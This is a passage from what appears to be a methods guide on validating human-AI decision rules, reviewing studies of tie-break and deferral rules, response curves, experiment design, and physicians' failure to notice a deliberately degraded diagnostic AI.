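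Shi and colleagues also describe two mistakes that nearly misled them. For one group of questions, leftover data from an earlier collection gave the unaided group about seven answers per question, while the groups with AI assistance had about three. The study scored the majority answer, which is more accurate when more people vote. If each person is right 70% of the time and errors are independent, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of seven 87%. The extra votes made AI assistance look harmful when it was not. On another dataset, the software discarded answers in an unexpected format. This removed 26% of the unaided answers but almost none from one of the assisted groups, which accounted for most of that group's apparent advantage. A validator should therefore count the judgements per case in each group before looking at accuracy.

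The replay needs to compare the proposed rule with three alternatives on the same cases: the person alone, the model alone and the rule now in use. Under the current rule, the model often advises a person, who then decides. Replaying that rule requires decisions that people made after seeing the advice, so unaided judgements are not enough.

### The tie-break rule on ten datasets

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) replayed the tie-break rule on ten datasets from earlier experiments, with more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. For each case, they applied the rule to every ordered pair of people who had judged it without advice, and compared the results with the decisions people made when the same model advised them. The rule was more accurate than the advised decisions in all ten datasets, with a pooled gain of 4.45 percentage points (95% interval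 3.73 to 5.27).

| Task | Model's accuracy | Gain over model as adviser, in points (95% interval) | Cases needing a second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 87% | 6.6 (3.0 to 10.3) | 49% |
| Rearrest of offenders | 67% | 5.8 (4.6 to 7.1) | 38% |
| Skin cancer, 20 dermatologists | 83% | 4.7 (−3.3 to 12.1) | 35% |
| Deepfake videos | 78% | 4.6 (1.1 to 7.8) | 42% |
| Skin cancer, 109 dermatologists | 80% | 3.3 (1.0 to 5.7) | 33% |
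| False news headlines | 52% | 3.0 (−4.2 to 9.9) | 48% |
| Colonoscopy, experts | 79% | 2.2 (0.9 to 3.5) | 20% |
| Sentiment of book reviews | 84% | 2.2 (1.0 to 3.4) | 22% |
| Colonoscopy, non-experts | 79% | 1.1 (−0.1 to 2.5) | 25% |
| Sentiment of beer reviews | 84% | 0.3 (−1.7 to 2.3) | 30% |

The ten gains average only 3.4 points. Weighting them by the number of cases gives about 4.5, but that figure largely reflects the rearrest study, which supplied more than half of the cases and used laypeople recruited online. The four medical rows are more relevant to a hospital. Their gains run from 1.1 to 4.7 points, and two of the intervals include zero. Getting second judgements also adds real work. The paper's text gives 22% of cases as the minimum that need one, but its table gives 20% for expert endoscopists.

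In the headlines row, much can depend on how the model's answers are recoded. The model answered "unsure" for about 65% of the true headlines, and Berger and colleagues followed the original study in counting those answers as wrong. A firm would be more likely to send such cases straight to a person, which is a different rule and needs its own replay.

Four of the datasets also included versions with AI explanations, 16 in all. Berger and colleagues report that the tie-break rule did better in 11, about equally well in two and worse in three. In three of the 11, however, people saw highlighted words or examples but not the model's prediction, so they had no advice to accept or reject. In the other eight, the probability that the gain exceeded one point ranged from 51% to 93%, which is modest support. The three losses were all on hotel reviews, by 6.0, 4.1 and 1.2 points. People working alone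 were right about these reviews only 51% of the time, so a second person's judgement was little better than chance. In the version with the largest loss, people saw the model's prediction and a statement of its accuracy.

Berger and colleagues also asked who should break the ties. In the studies where the same people judged with and without advice, they sorted people into low, middle and high performers. With a high-performing tie-breaker, the rule beat the adviser arrangement by 17 points when the first person was a low performer and by 5.6 when that person was a high performer. With a low-performing tie-breaker, it did 1 to 3.3 points worse. These results suggest using the best staff as tie-breakers, but the gains are probably overestimated. People were sorted by the same unaided judgements that the replay then scored, so those who had been lucky were more likely to be classed as high performers,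 and their lucky judgements then raised the rule's score. In the larger skin cancer study, each dermatologist had judged only about 14 images, which gives a standard error of around 12 percentage points for one person's accuracy. Ranking people on half of the cases and replaying the rule on the other half avoids this problem.

### What the independence formula gets wrong

A validator without stored judgements may be tempted to calculate the rule's accuracy from two numbers. If the person is right with probability p, the model with probability m, and all errors are independent, Berger and colleagues' formula for the tie-break rule is:

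tie-break accuracy = pm + p²(1 − m) + (1 − p)mp

The first term covers cases where the first person and the model are both right. In the second, the model is wrong, but the first person and the tie-breaker are right. In the third, the first person is wrong, but the model and the tie-breaker are right.

The adviser arrangement needs two more quantities, both measured when the person and the model disagree. The hit rate h is how often people accept advice that is correct, and the false-alarm rate f is how often they accept advice that is wrong:

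adviser accuracy = pm + p(1 − m)(1 − f) + (1 − p)mh

Across the ten datasets, the model was right in 77% of cases. It disagreed with the first person and was right in 21% of all cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13%. The paper does not compare the model's accuracy with the first person's, but these averages imply that the first person was right in about 69% of cases.

| First person and model | If errors were independent | Observed |
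|---|---|---|
| Both right | 53.1% | 56% |
| Only the model right | 23.9% | 21% |
| Only the person right | 15.9% | 13% |
| Both wrong | 7.1% | 10% |

The independence formula predicts that the tie-break rule will be right in 80.6% of cases. In the data, the tie-breaker was right in 71% of disagreements where the model was right and 47% of those where the model was wrong, so the rule's accuracy is 56 + 0.71 × 21 + 0.47 × 13, or about 77.0%.

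People receiving advice accepted it in 34% of the disagreements where it was correct and rejected it in 80% of those where it was wrong. Their accuracy is therefore 56 + 0.34 × 21 + 0.80 × 13, or about 73.5%. The independence formula gives 73.9%. Assuming independence hardly changes the estimate for advice, but it adds more than three points to the tie-break rule's estimate and nearly doubles that rule's apparent advantage, from 3.5 points to 6.6.

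Multiplying averages from different datasets is only approximate, but a second calculation gives nearly the same answer. Berger and colleagues estimate that the tie-break rule scores 15.9 points higher than unaided people where the model is right and 17.2 points lower where the model is wrong. Starting from 69%, that gives 69 + 0.77 × 15.9 − 0.23 × 17.2, or 77.3%.

Both results are about the same as the model's own 77%, so on average the tie-break rule recovered what people lost by rejecting good advice but did little better than accepting the model's answer every time. Accuracy varies widely between tasks. For the hotel reviews, the formula gives the tie-break rule about 69%, far below the model's 87%. For the book reviews, where people were right 88% of the time and the model 84%, it gives 95%, although shared errors would lower that figure. The rule is most attractive where people are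 good at the task, or where the law requires a person to approve each decision.

Shi and colleagues call the extra overlap in errors the excess joint error. Here it is 10% − 7.1%, or about 2.9 percentage points. With both accuracies fixed, each extra point of joint error lowers the share of cases that only the person gets right by one point, and those are the only model errors a rule could correct.

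The hit and false-alarm rates also help to explain why advice fails. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates the ability to tell good advice from bad (d′) from the general tendency to reject advice (c):

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −½ [z(h) + z(f)]

The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. With h = 0.34 and f = 0.20, z gives −0.41 and −0.84, so d′ is 0.43 and c is 0.63. A d′ of zero would mean people accepted good and bad advice equally often. The positive c means they tended to reject both kinds of advice.

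The two measures call for different remedies. For the hotel reviews, people could have matched the tie-break rule by accepting more advice. For the book reviews, c was already close to zero, so people could have closed the gap only by getting much better at spotting the model's mistakes. Berger and colleagues report that this analysis correctly identified the better arrangement in 37 of 41 comparisons. However, the hit and false-alarm rates came from the same decisions whose accuracy they were used to predict, which makes the result less impressive.

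### Testing for information the model lacks

The tie-break rule gives people a say in every case, but a firm could instead look for the cases where their judgement improves the predictions. An earlier example compared outcomes among cases that one model scored similarly. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) extends that comparison to a class of models, which answers the objection that a better model would have made the person unnecessary.

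The procedure starts with the models that the firm could realistically use. It then divides the cases into groups within which none of those models can separate positives from negatives, meaning that the covariance between any model's prediction and the outcome is at most a small number α. The last step is to compute the covariance between the person's judgement and the outcome in each group. If it is clearly above zero, the person is using information that the models miss.

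Alur and colleagues prove that predicting the outcome from the person's judgement, with a separate straight-line fit in each group, gives a mean squared error at least 4 × covariance² − 2α lower than that of any model in the class. In the earlier example, 200 cases had scores near 0.5. The person called 90 of them positive, and 60 of those were positive. The person called the other 110 negative, but 40 of those were positive. The covariance between the person's answers and the outcomes is 0.30 − 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.075. If no available model can separate these cases, so that α is zero, using the person's answers lowers the mean squared error by at least 0.0225, from 0.25 to about 0.23.

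One study tried the test on 500 chest X-rays, with eight leading models and three radiologists looking for a collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists and the models performed about equally well. But on the 148 X-rays where all eight models reported a collapse, the radiologists could still tell some of the healthy patients from the sick. Of these, one radiologist correctly identified 84.0% of the collapsed lungs and 42.9% of the healthy ones.

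Whether the radiologists should decide those cases depends on how much worse a missed collapse is than a false alarm. The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung and 42 did not. The models reported a collapse every time, so they were right on 106. The radiologist just described corrected 18 false alarms but missed 17 collapsed lungs, and so was right on 107. Another was also right on 107, and the third on only 97. Alur and colleagues measured performance by a correlation, which is zero for anyone who always gives the same answer, so radiologists with any ability to separate the patients score higher than the models.

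The reference answers also came from a majority of five other radiologists. If radiologists share a habit of reading certain shadows the same way, that habit would count as information in the test. Reference answers from a different source, such as CT scans, would avoid this problem.

In a second application, people looked at photographs of groups that had tried an escape-room puzzle and predicted whether each group had succeeded. A model using 33 features of the photographs was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best group of human predictors. But people's answers predicted success among cases that the model scored alike. Alur and colleagues had tested against a broad class of simple decision trees, so no tree of that kind could have replaced the people. A model that worked from the photographs themselves might have replaced them, since the people saw the whole picture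 and the trees had only the 33 features. The result therefore holds only for the class of models tested, and the validator should repeat the test when a stronger model becomes available.

### Deferring when the model is unsure

CoDoC, which Dvijotham and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, is a well-known medical example of a deferral rule. It learns from past cases when to rely on a diagnostic model and when to defer to clinicians. Researchers have since replayed similar rules for checking the output of AI systems.

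*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested such a rule on 1,918 sentences written by Gemini models. The task was to decide whether each sentence was factually accurate. An AI rater searched the web and judged every sentence up to 50 times. Its answer was its most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of verdicts that agreed with that answer. The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the majority verdict of human raters was right on 80.6%.

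The AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower on 280 sentences. People were right on 71.3% of these and the AI on 60.5%. Using the human answers for those 280 and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points to 89.3%. The whole gain comes from about 30 sentences, and it required several people per sentence (5.5 ratings on average). In a later round, single unaided raters were right on 69.3% of the same 280, which would reduce the gain to about 1.3 points.

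Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they did not choose the threshold on separate data. They picked 0.62 because it was among the best on the same sentences they used to report their results. Other thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so a lucky choice is unlikely to explain the whole gain. When they later collected new human ratings of those sentences, the same threshold gave 90.3%. This supports using the rule with new ratings but does not show whether it works on new sentences.

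Two follow-up studies, which share one researcher with the first, did hold cases back for testing. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used questions on subjects from science to lie detection, with GPT-5-mini as the AI. They set the thresholds on 40% of the cases and tested them on the rest. One of their rules had two thresholds, and they searched more than 10,000 pairs for each group of questions, so some pair would look good on the first 40% by luck alone. On the 952 test cases, deferral reached 69.3% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone, a difference of about four cases.

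Shi and colleagues tested deferral more widely. On their safety questions, the majority answer of unaided people was right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. People were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so someone who always knew which to follow would have scored 78.0%. The researchers then tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human-model pairing. They fitted the rules on training questions and, for each combination, kept the rule that did best on the test questions. Although this selection favoured the rules, they scored on average 0.3 points below the people or the model alone, whichever was better.

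The difficulty was knowing which party to follow. When one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet were picked at random, the right one had the higher stated confidence 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 68% for Google's Gemini and 64% for people, using their level of agreement in place of stated confidence. Recalibrating the scores did not reliably help.

Because the tasks, models and raters differed so much, the change from +1.6 to +0.4 to −0.3 doesn't measure the effect of holding cases back. How well people did where the AI was unsure more directly explains at least part of the change. The Google DeepMind raters were better than the AI on the sentences where it was unsure. In Xu and colleagues' study, unaided people were right on 28.4% of the questions where the AI was least confident and the AI on 37.7%, so those questions were hard for both people and the AI.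 A validator can compare people's accuracy with the AI's on such cases before fitting any threshold.

### What stored judgements leave out

A replay uses answers that people gave without knowing about the rule, and assumes they would have given the same answers with it in force. Under a tie-break rule, the first reader knows that a colleague will look at the case if the model disagrees, and may take less care. A busy reader may also learn to guess the model's answer, because agreement closes the case. The tie-breaker sees a different mix of cases from before, and knows that the first reader and the model disagreed on each one.

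The judgements also go out of date. Between Jain and colleagues' first and last rounds, the accuracy of unaided raters from the same pool rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing raters the AI's search results and evidence helped in the middle round but not in the last. Showing them its full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A replay using only the first round would have given wrong estimates of both the raters' accuracy and the value of the assistance.

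Unaided judgements are an especially poor guide to how a rule will perform if it shows people the model's output. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, Shi and colleagues found that the majority answer was right 36.7% of the time when people worked unaided, but 20.6% of the time when they saw Sonnet's three best candidate answers. At the lower rate, a rule that picked the right answer whenever either Sonnet or the majority had it would be right on about 72.4% of all questions, down from 78.0%. Shi and colleagues could not establish that they had assigned people to the conditions at random, so part of the difference may come from who was in each group.

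The validator can at least calculate how far tie-breakers' accuracy could fall before the tie-break rule lost its advantage. Averaged across Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, the rule is 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the adviser arrangement and sends 34% of cases to a second person. If tie-breakers become about 10 points less accurate once they know why a case has reached them, the advantage disappears. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment were seven points less accurate when a message told them the model had deferred, although that drop could have been due to chance. A drop of that size would leave the tie-break rule about one point ahead.

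## Experiments with decision-makers before launch

In an experiment, people use the rule on past cases with known answers. This can measure what a replay has to assume, such as how accurate tie-breakers are under the rule itself. But each combination of cut-offs and display is a different rule, and no organisation can test them all on people. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested a way to avoid most of that work. They measured how people responded to one display, predicted how accurate other rules would be, and checked the predictions on new people. The results below are from the August 2026 version of this fact-checking study.

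### The response curve

The response curve, V(x), is the share of cases that people classify correctly when they see a calibrated model score of x. If people see a score of 0.8 on 500 cases and get 390 right, V(0.8) is 0.78.

If the model decided those 500 cases itself, it would call them all positive and be right on 80%. A calibrated model that decides alone is right on a share max(x, 1 − x) of the cases with score x, so automating is better wherever

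V(x) < max(x, 1 − x)

People could match the model by always following its score. If V(x) is below the model's level, they overrule the score wrongly more often than rightly.

The curve helps predict how other rules would perform only if it stays the same when the rule changes. Agarwal and colleagues therefore assume that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they learn from the display. The wording and the mix of scores behind the probability must make no difference. For example, people shown 0.7 must be as accurate when every case scored 0.7 as when half the cases scored 0.5 and half scored 0.9. The assumption does not require people to be rational. They can overrate their own opinion or put in less effort, as long as their response depends only on the probability.

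The assumption can fail when a person has exactly the same information as the model. If the model scores a single case 0.5, the person is guessing too, and is right half the time. Now suppose the screen shows 0.5 as the average for a batch in which the model scores half the cases 1 and the rest 0. The person is also certain about each case and gets them all right, although the screen shows the same number.

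The shape of the curve determines how precisely to show the score. In the experiment, V was about 0.73 at a score of 0.24 and 0.79 at 0.81. If half the cases had each score, people who saw the scores would be right in 76% of them. If the screen showed only the average score, 0.525, they would be right in about 63%. The curve is convex, meaning it sags in the middle, and with such a curve, showing the exact score is always at least as good as showing a less precise one.

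### Measuring the curve

In stage 1, run in July 2024, 1,501 Americans recruited online each judged 30 statements, giving 45,030 judgements. Annotators had written the statements from Wikipedia text and tables, and 65.4% were true. Participants saw each statement with a link to a Google search and a calibrated score from GPT-4o, which had no web access. They then used a slider to estimate the probability that the statement was true, and anything above 50% counted as "true".

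People were right 73.5% of the time, and the model alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. These similar averages hide large differences between scores:

| Score shown | People who see the score | Model alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 73% | 76% |
| 0.57 | 64% | 57% |
| 0.81 | 79% | 81% |

People did better than the model when the score was between 0.33 and 0.69, and worse outside that range. At 0.5, where the model was no better than chance, they were right 62% of the time. Based on these figures, the best rule lets the model decide cases outside that range and people decide the rest with the score displayed.

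### Five predictions and five results

In September 2024, 2,000 new participants each judged 40 statements, eight under each of five rules. The predictions in the table come from the stage 1 curve.

| Rule | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides below 0.33 and above 0.69; people see the score on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% | −0.2 |
| Model decides below 0.40 and above 0.67; people see no scores on the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% | −0.1 |
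| People decide everything and see the score | 73.5% | 72.3% | −1.2 |
| People decide everything and see one of three signals ("stoplight") | 73.2% | 72.5% | −0.7 |
| People decide everything without AI help | 67.3% | 68.9% | +1.6 |

People who saw no individual scores still learned what share of the statements they were shown was true. That share was 57% under the second rule and 65% under the last. The stoplight also showed the average score in each of three bands.

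The predictions put the five rules in nearly the right order. The two rules with automation came first, and working without AI help came last. Contrary to the predictions, the stoplight did slightly better than the full score, but the difference of 0.2 points could easily be due to chance.

The two closest matches are weaker evidence than they look. Participants never saw the statements that the model decided, and Agarwal and colleagues calculated the accuracy on those from the scores. Under the best rule, the model decided more than half of the statements, so the prediction and the result were calculated the same way for that share. A miss of 0.2 points over all statements is therefore about 0.4 points on the ones that people judged. The researchers had also calibrated the model on the same collection of statements they used in the experiment. A firm needs to check that its scores remain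 calibrated on later cases.

The two largest prediction errors have different causes. Everyone used the third rule in the table in stage 1, so predicting its result required no assumption about how people respond to a new display. Its shortfall of 1.2 points must come from chance or from differences between the stages. Stage 2 participants worked faster, judged more statements and switched between rules.

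To separate such differences from failures of the assumption, the researchers re-estimated the curve using data from the stage 2 participants who saw every score. The new curve's predictions for the two automation rules and the stoplight were all within 0.5 points of the results. Its prediction for people without AI help was slightly worse than before, at 66.9% against the measured 68.9%.

That miss therefore seems to come from the assumption itself. People without AI help knew only that about 65% of the statements were true, so the method predicted that they would do as well as people who saw a score of 0.65. But their statements included many on which the model was confident, and those also seem to have been slightly easier for people. This is a mild form of the shared knowledge described above. Assuming that human and model information overlapped completely would have given a predicted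 accuracy of 73.5%, much further from the result.

An error of 1.6 points can still matter for a decision. The stage 1 curve predicted that showing people the score would add 6.2 points to their unaided accuracy, but the measured gain was about 3.4. A firm that had paid for the display because of the forecast would have gained little more than half the improvement it expected. The forecasts were accurate enough to distinguish rules that differed by several points, but a predicted advantage of 0.3 points, such as the one for showing scores on the deferred statements, is too small to act on.

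The response curve predicted accuracy much better than a replay of unaided judgements would have. A replay, which uses people's accuracy without AI help, would predict 61% for statements in the lowest stoplight band and 74% for those in the highest. The curve predicted 73% and 79%, and the results were 73% and 78%. A replay is wrong here because it leaves out changes in how people classify a statement after learning that it is probably false.

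### Applying the method to another rule

A clinic could follow the same steps with its own radiologists. Suppose the model scores 400 of 1,000 past scans at 0.1, 300 at 0.5 and 300 at 0.9. Radiologists who see the scores read 84%, 68% and 85% of these groups correctly, or 795 scans in all. If the model decided the 700 scans scored 0.1 or 0.9, it would be right on 630. Adding the radiologists' 204 correct readings of the other 300 scans gives a predicted total of 834 correct decisions.

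The clinic then tests the rule on radiologists who did not take part before and who see only the doubtful scans. It knows in advance that they must get more than 165 (55%) of the 300 doubtful scans right for the rule to beat the 795 that radiologists get right when they see every score. If their readings are independent, 300 scans are enough to estimate the expected 68% to within about five points, and so to distinguish it from 55%.

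The clinic should write these numbers down before the second experiment. Agarwal and colleagues registered their plan, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), at the start of stage 1. The plan specified the outcomes, the sample sizes and the test of whether the curve stayed stable. Six weeks later, they added the five rules and their exact cut-offs. The amendment contains no predicted percentages, though the registered method and the stage 1 data largely determine them. Stating the percentages would take no real effort and would leave less room for argument. Agarwal and colleagues also kept the details out of the public registry entry so that participants could not learn what the study was testing.

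Once the clinic has the curve, it can rule out some ideas, such as exaggerating the scores, without another experiment. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that accuracy would be 74.7% if people took exaggerated scores at face value, compared with 73.5% with honest scores. Once people learned what the exaggerated scores meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, because the exaggeration would also have blurred differences between cases. They did not test exaggerated scores on participants. They also calculated that giving better and worse performers different cut-offs would raise accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

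An averaging rule would also have added little. A formula fitted to combine each person's stated probability with the model score was right on 75.3% of the statements, compared with 74.9% for the best deferral rule. The formula also requires a person to judge every statement.

Because V describes people, a firm can also use it to forecast results with a newer model, if people respond to the new scores as they did to the old ones.

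### Effort when the model is confident

People spent less time on statements that the model scored with high confidence. In stage 1, they took about 40% less time at a score of 1 than at 0.5. In stage 2, showing the scores reduced the average time per statement from 48.3 to 44.6 seconds, and the share of statements for which people reported using outside sources from 69% to 63%. Time per statement fell by about seven seconds for scores above 0.75, but by only one second for scores between 0.25 and 0.75.

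This is sensible if checking is tiring and the model is usually right, but it becomes harmful when people no longer notice the model's mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how often people would have been right from their own information alone, and found that showing the scores reduced this by only 0.1 points on average. When the score was below 0.25, the drop was 2.7 points, with a standard error of 1.3.

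Overconfidence reduced participants' accuracy more than their slight neglect of the AI did. When they were certain that a statement was false, it was true 29% of the time. Using both sources of information perfectly would have added 2.2 points to their accuracy. Correcting overconfidence alone would have added 1.7, and correcting the neglect of the AI would have added 0.1. The researchers had not registered this analysis, and it depends on further assumptions about how people form their judgements.

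Reduced effort may matter more in other settings. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua (2022) in which more precise AI assessments reduced recruiters' effort by nearly 40%, and overall accuracy was higher with a less precise AI. Where effort falls like this, the response curve would no longer be convex, and hiding part of the score could help. A validator should therefore record time spent as well as accuracy at each score.

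Automation saves far more time than the display does. People spent an average of 44.6 seconds per statement when they judged every statement with the scores. The average, which includes statements that nobody read, was 20.0 seconds under the best rule and 16.0 under the automation rule without scores. A firm might prefer the rule without scores because it is only 0.2 points less accurate and doesn't need a display.

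### Participants, cases and payment

Researchers can afford to collect tens of thousands of judgements from online participants, but professionals may make different mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues compared their online participants with the radiologists in the earlier study by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz. When evidence should have multiplied the odds of a positive case by 4, the radiologists treated it as if it multiplied them by about 1.4 if it came from the AI and about 3.3 if it was their own. For the online participants, the multipliers were 3.0 for the AI's evidence and 9.2 for their own. The radiologists neglected the AI and roughly understood their own ability, while the online participants were fairly open to the AI but greatly overrated themselves, so training designed for one group would address the wrong problem in the other.

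The two studies still reached similar conclusions about design. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution, unless training or some other remedy could correct the radiologists' mistakes, the best arrangement was to give most cases either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist assisted by AI.

Expertise also seems to affect how readily people accept wrong advice. *AI in the hands of imperfect users* (2022) cites evidence that people who know less about the field are more likely to follow such advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, used an AI dermatology tool that explained its reasoning. The tendency to believe a wrong but fluent diagnosis was much weaker among people with more clinical training, but it did not disappear. It is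 reasonable to compare many displays on online participants and then measure the curve on the staff who will use the rule.

Professionals are harder to recruit and have less time. *Do as AI say* (2021) used only eight cases because few physicians would have finished a longer study. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (2024) compared two groups of ten physicians, one of which also assessed whether the AI's suggestions were right. In that group, 41.5% of diagnoses were correct, compared with 46% in the control group. The confidence interval for the difference ran from about 13 points worse to 4 points better, so the study could not show whether the added assessment helped or harmed.

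A short calculation beforehand would have given warning. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two rules, at the usual 5% significance level, each rule needs about

n = 2p(1 − p) · (2.8/d)²

independent judgements, where p is the typical accuracy. With p = 0.75, detecting five points takes about 1,180 judgements per rule, and detecting 1.4 points takes 15,000. Agarwal and colleagues planned for 1.4 points and had 16,000 judgements per rule.

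Judgements by the same person resemble each other, so the experiment needs more of them. If any two have a correlation of 0.05 and each person makes 40, the 1,180 judgements needed for each rule must be multiplied by 1 + 39 × 0.05, or 2.95, which means 87 people for each rule. Fewer people are needed if everyone works under both rules in random order, because differences in skill then largely cancel out.

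When each participant works under several rules, experience with one may affect behaviour under the next. Agarwal and colleagues checked for this by comparing only the first rule each participant used. The broad pattern was the same, but the stoplight was 2.2 points ahead of the full score instead of 0.2. The standard error was about 1.2 points, so that could be chance. The check is much less precise because it discards four-fifths of the data.

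The cases should have a realistic base rate. Someone who answered "true" to every statement in the fact-checking experiment would have been right 65.4% of the time, only 3.5 percentage points less often than people without AI help. With an equal mix of true and false statements, they would have been right 50% of the time. A realistic base rate requires many cases when the condition is rare. At a base rate of 5%, it takes 1,000 scans to include 50 diseased patients. Adding extra diseased patients would change what people expect to see, and Pesenti and colleagues' galaxy experiment suggests that such changes affect accuracy. The validator can instead add scans with scores near the cut-offs and weight the results by how common each score is in practice. This keeps the displayed scores accurate, although people still see an unusual number of doubtful scans.

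A proxy task, such as checking Wikipedia statements, has known answers, but these contain errors. When Agarwal and colleagues reviewed 50 statements, they disagreed with the official answer on three and could not settle another three. In a real task, such as reviewing old loan files, staff can use the knowledge they use at work, but the validator must remove anything that reveals the outcome. Online participants may also use their own AI tools. The participants' behaviour suggested that few did so in 2024, but a validator can't assume the same of a new experiment.

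Payment should reward what the organisation wants from the rule. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct classification, or about $7.70 for 30 statements at the average accuracy. They could also win $20 in a lottery, and their chance of winning rose with the accuracy of their stated probabilities. Because the prize was fixed, participants had the same reason to be honest whatever their attitude to risk. A clinic that considers a missed disease five times as bad as a false alarm should use that ratio in both the payment and V, which can measure average loss instead of accuracy. But paid participants still aren't responsible for a patient, and only a randomised trial in the workplace can show how people behave when they are.

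Participants also learned the correct answer after every statement. Loan officers wait months or years to find out whether they were right, so an experiment for a bank should usually leave this feedback out.

### Judging before or after seeing the model's answer

The validator must also decide whether people record their own judgement before they see the model's. Doing so lets the validator measure weight on advice, and it might keep people from accepting a wrong answer without thinking. Psychologists call this second use a cognitive forcing technique. But recording a judgement first takes time and, as in Green and Chen's experiment, can change how people respond to the advice.

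When staff are free to choose, some may assess a case before looking at the model's recommendation and others may look at the recommendation first. In *Nothing works without the doctor* (2022), physicians described how they used an AI decision-support system in an experiment. A large proportion preferred to make a full assessment first and then use the recommendation to question it, while others started from the recommendation. An experiment that requires everyone to use the same order therefore tests a change in working habits as well as the model.

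When people see the model's score immediately, the validator can measure their unaided accuracy by giving them other cases without a score, as Agarwal and colleagues did. If the organisation has not decided whether people should see the score before or after making their own judgement, the validator can randomly assign them to one order or the other. A recent study of heart sounds did this with a model that became steadily worse.

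### Making the model wrong on purpose

The response curve shows how people react to a calibrated score. It can't predict what they will do if the model fails, which is when many organisations expect human review to help most. Researchers test this by giving people a faulty model.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told the physicians that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. In four successive blocks of ten recordings, the AI was right 90%, 60%, 50% and 0% of the time. In the last block, the picture of the sound also came from a different recording. Half the physicians saw the AI's answer first, and the other half answered before seeing it and could then revise their answer.

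Accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. When the AI was working well, the physicians did worse than it would have done alone. In the other three blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than they did unaided. Only 12.5% mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and only 37.5% reported it when the researchers asked directly about changes.

Answering before seeing the AI's answer did not protect the physicians. In the last block, those who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The spread of individual results implies a standard error of about seven points for that difference, so it could be due to chance, but it is still evidence against a large benefit from judging first. The unaided accuracy of the physicians who answered first did not decline significantly over the session, so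 tiredness probably doesn't explain the overall fall. Their confidence in their own first answers declined sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the AI's reported 96% accuracy may have led these physicians to doubt themselves rather than the AI.

The test is artificial in several ways. Real models seldom drop from 90% to 0% accuracy within 40 cases. Because there were only two possible answers, anyone who realised that the model was always wrong could get the right answer by reversing it. The physicians had a sound and a few facts about the patient, but could not examine the patient. More than a third of them were final-year medical students. The blocks always came in the same order, and the mismatched pictures appeared only in the last one, so the study can't separate their effect from that of the wrong answers. It shows that physicians can miss a severe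 failure even when they have heard the evidence themselves, but not how often a particular hospital's staff would miss one.

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians who saw patients' outcomes would learn that an AI's labels were meaningless. In two online experiments with 223 physicians in total, each physician decided, for each of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, whether to give a new drug. The AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. In fact, the drug worked equally well for both groups in the first experiment and did nothing for either in the second. The physicians learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered, and at the end they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

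| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug / without it | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| Share treated: high / low sensitivity | 89% / 56% | 78% / 37% |
| Correct rating of effectiveness | 50 | 0 |
| Average rating: high / low sensitivity | 69.5 / 51.0 | 67.6 / 47.2 |

In the first experiment, the false labels led physicians to withhold the drug from patients who needed it. The average physician left about 13 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients untreated, and between six and seven of those would have recovered only with the drug. In the "high sensitivity" group, the average physician left between one and two such patients untreated.

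In the first experiment, following the labels also deprived the physicians of evidence, because they left only about three "high sensitivity" patients untreated, too few to show what happens without the drug. They rated the drug at 69.5 on average for that group, and 70% of the treated patients recovered, so many may have judged the drug by that recovery rate alone. Lack of evidence explains less in the second experiment, where the average physician treated 11 "low sensitivity" patients and left 19 untreated. About 70% recovered either way, yet the physicians rated the ineffective drug at 47 for that group.

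Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been reasonable, because the physicians knew nothing else about the disease and medicine trains them to respect established classifications. The researchers did not say whether anyone had validated the AI, and they suggest that physicians would probably have given more weight to the outcomes if the AI had been described as experimental. Neither experiment had a group that saw no labels or saw the same labels from a human source, so the results can't show how much of the effect was due to the AI. An earlier experiment by the same team found a similar pattern among laypeople without presenting the classification as AI-based.

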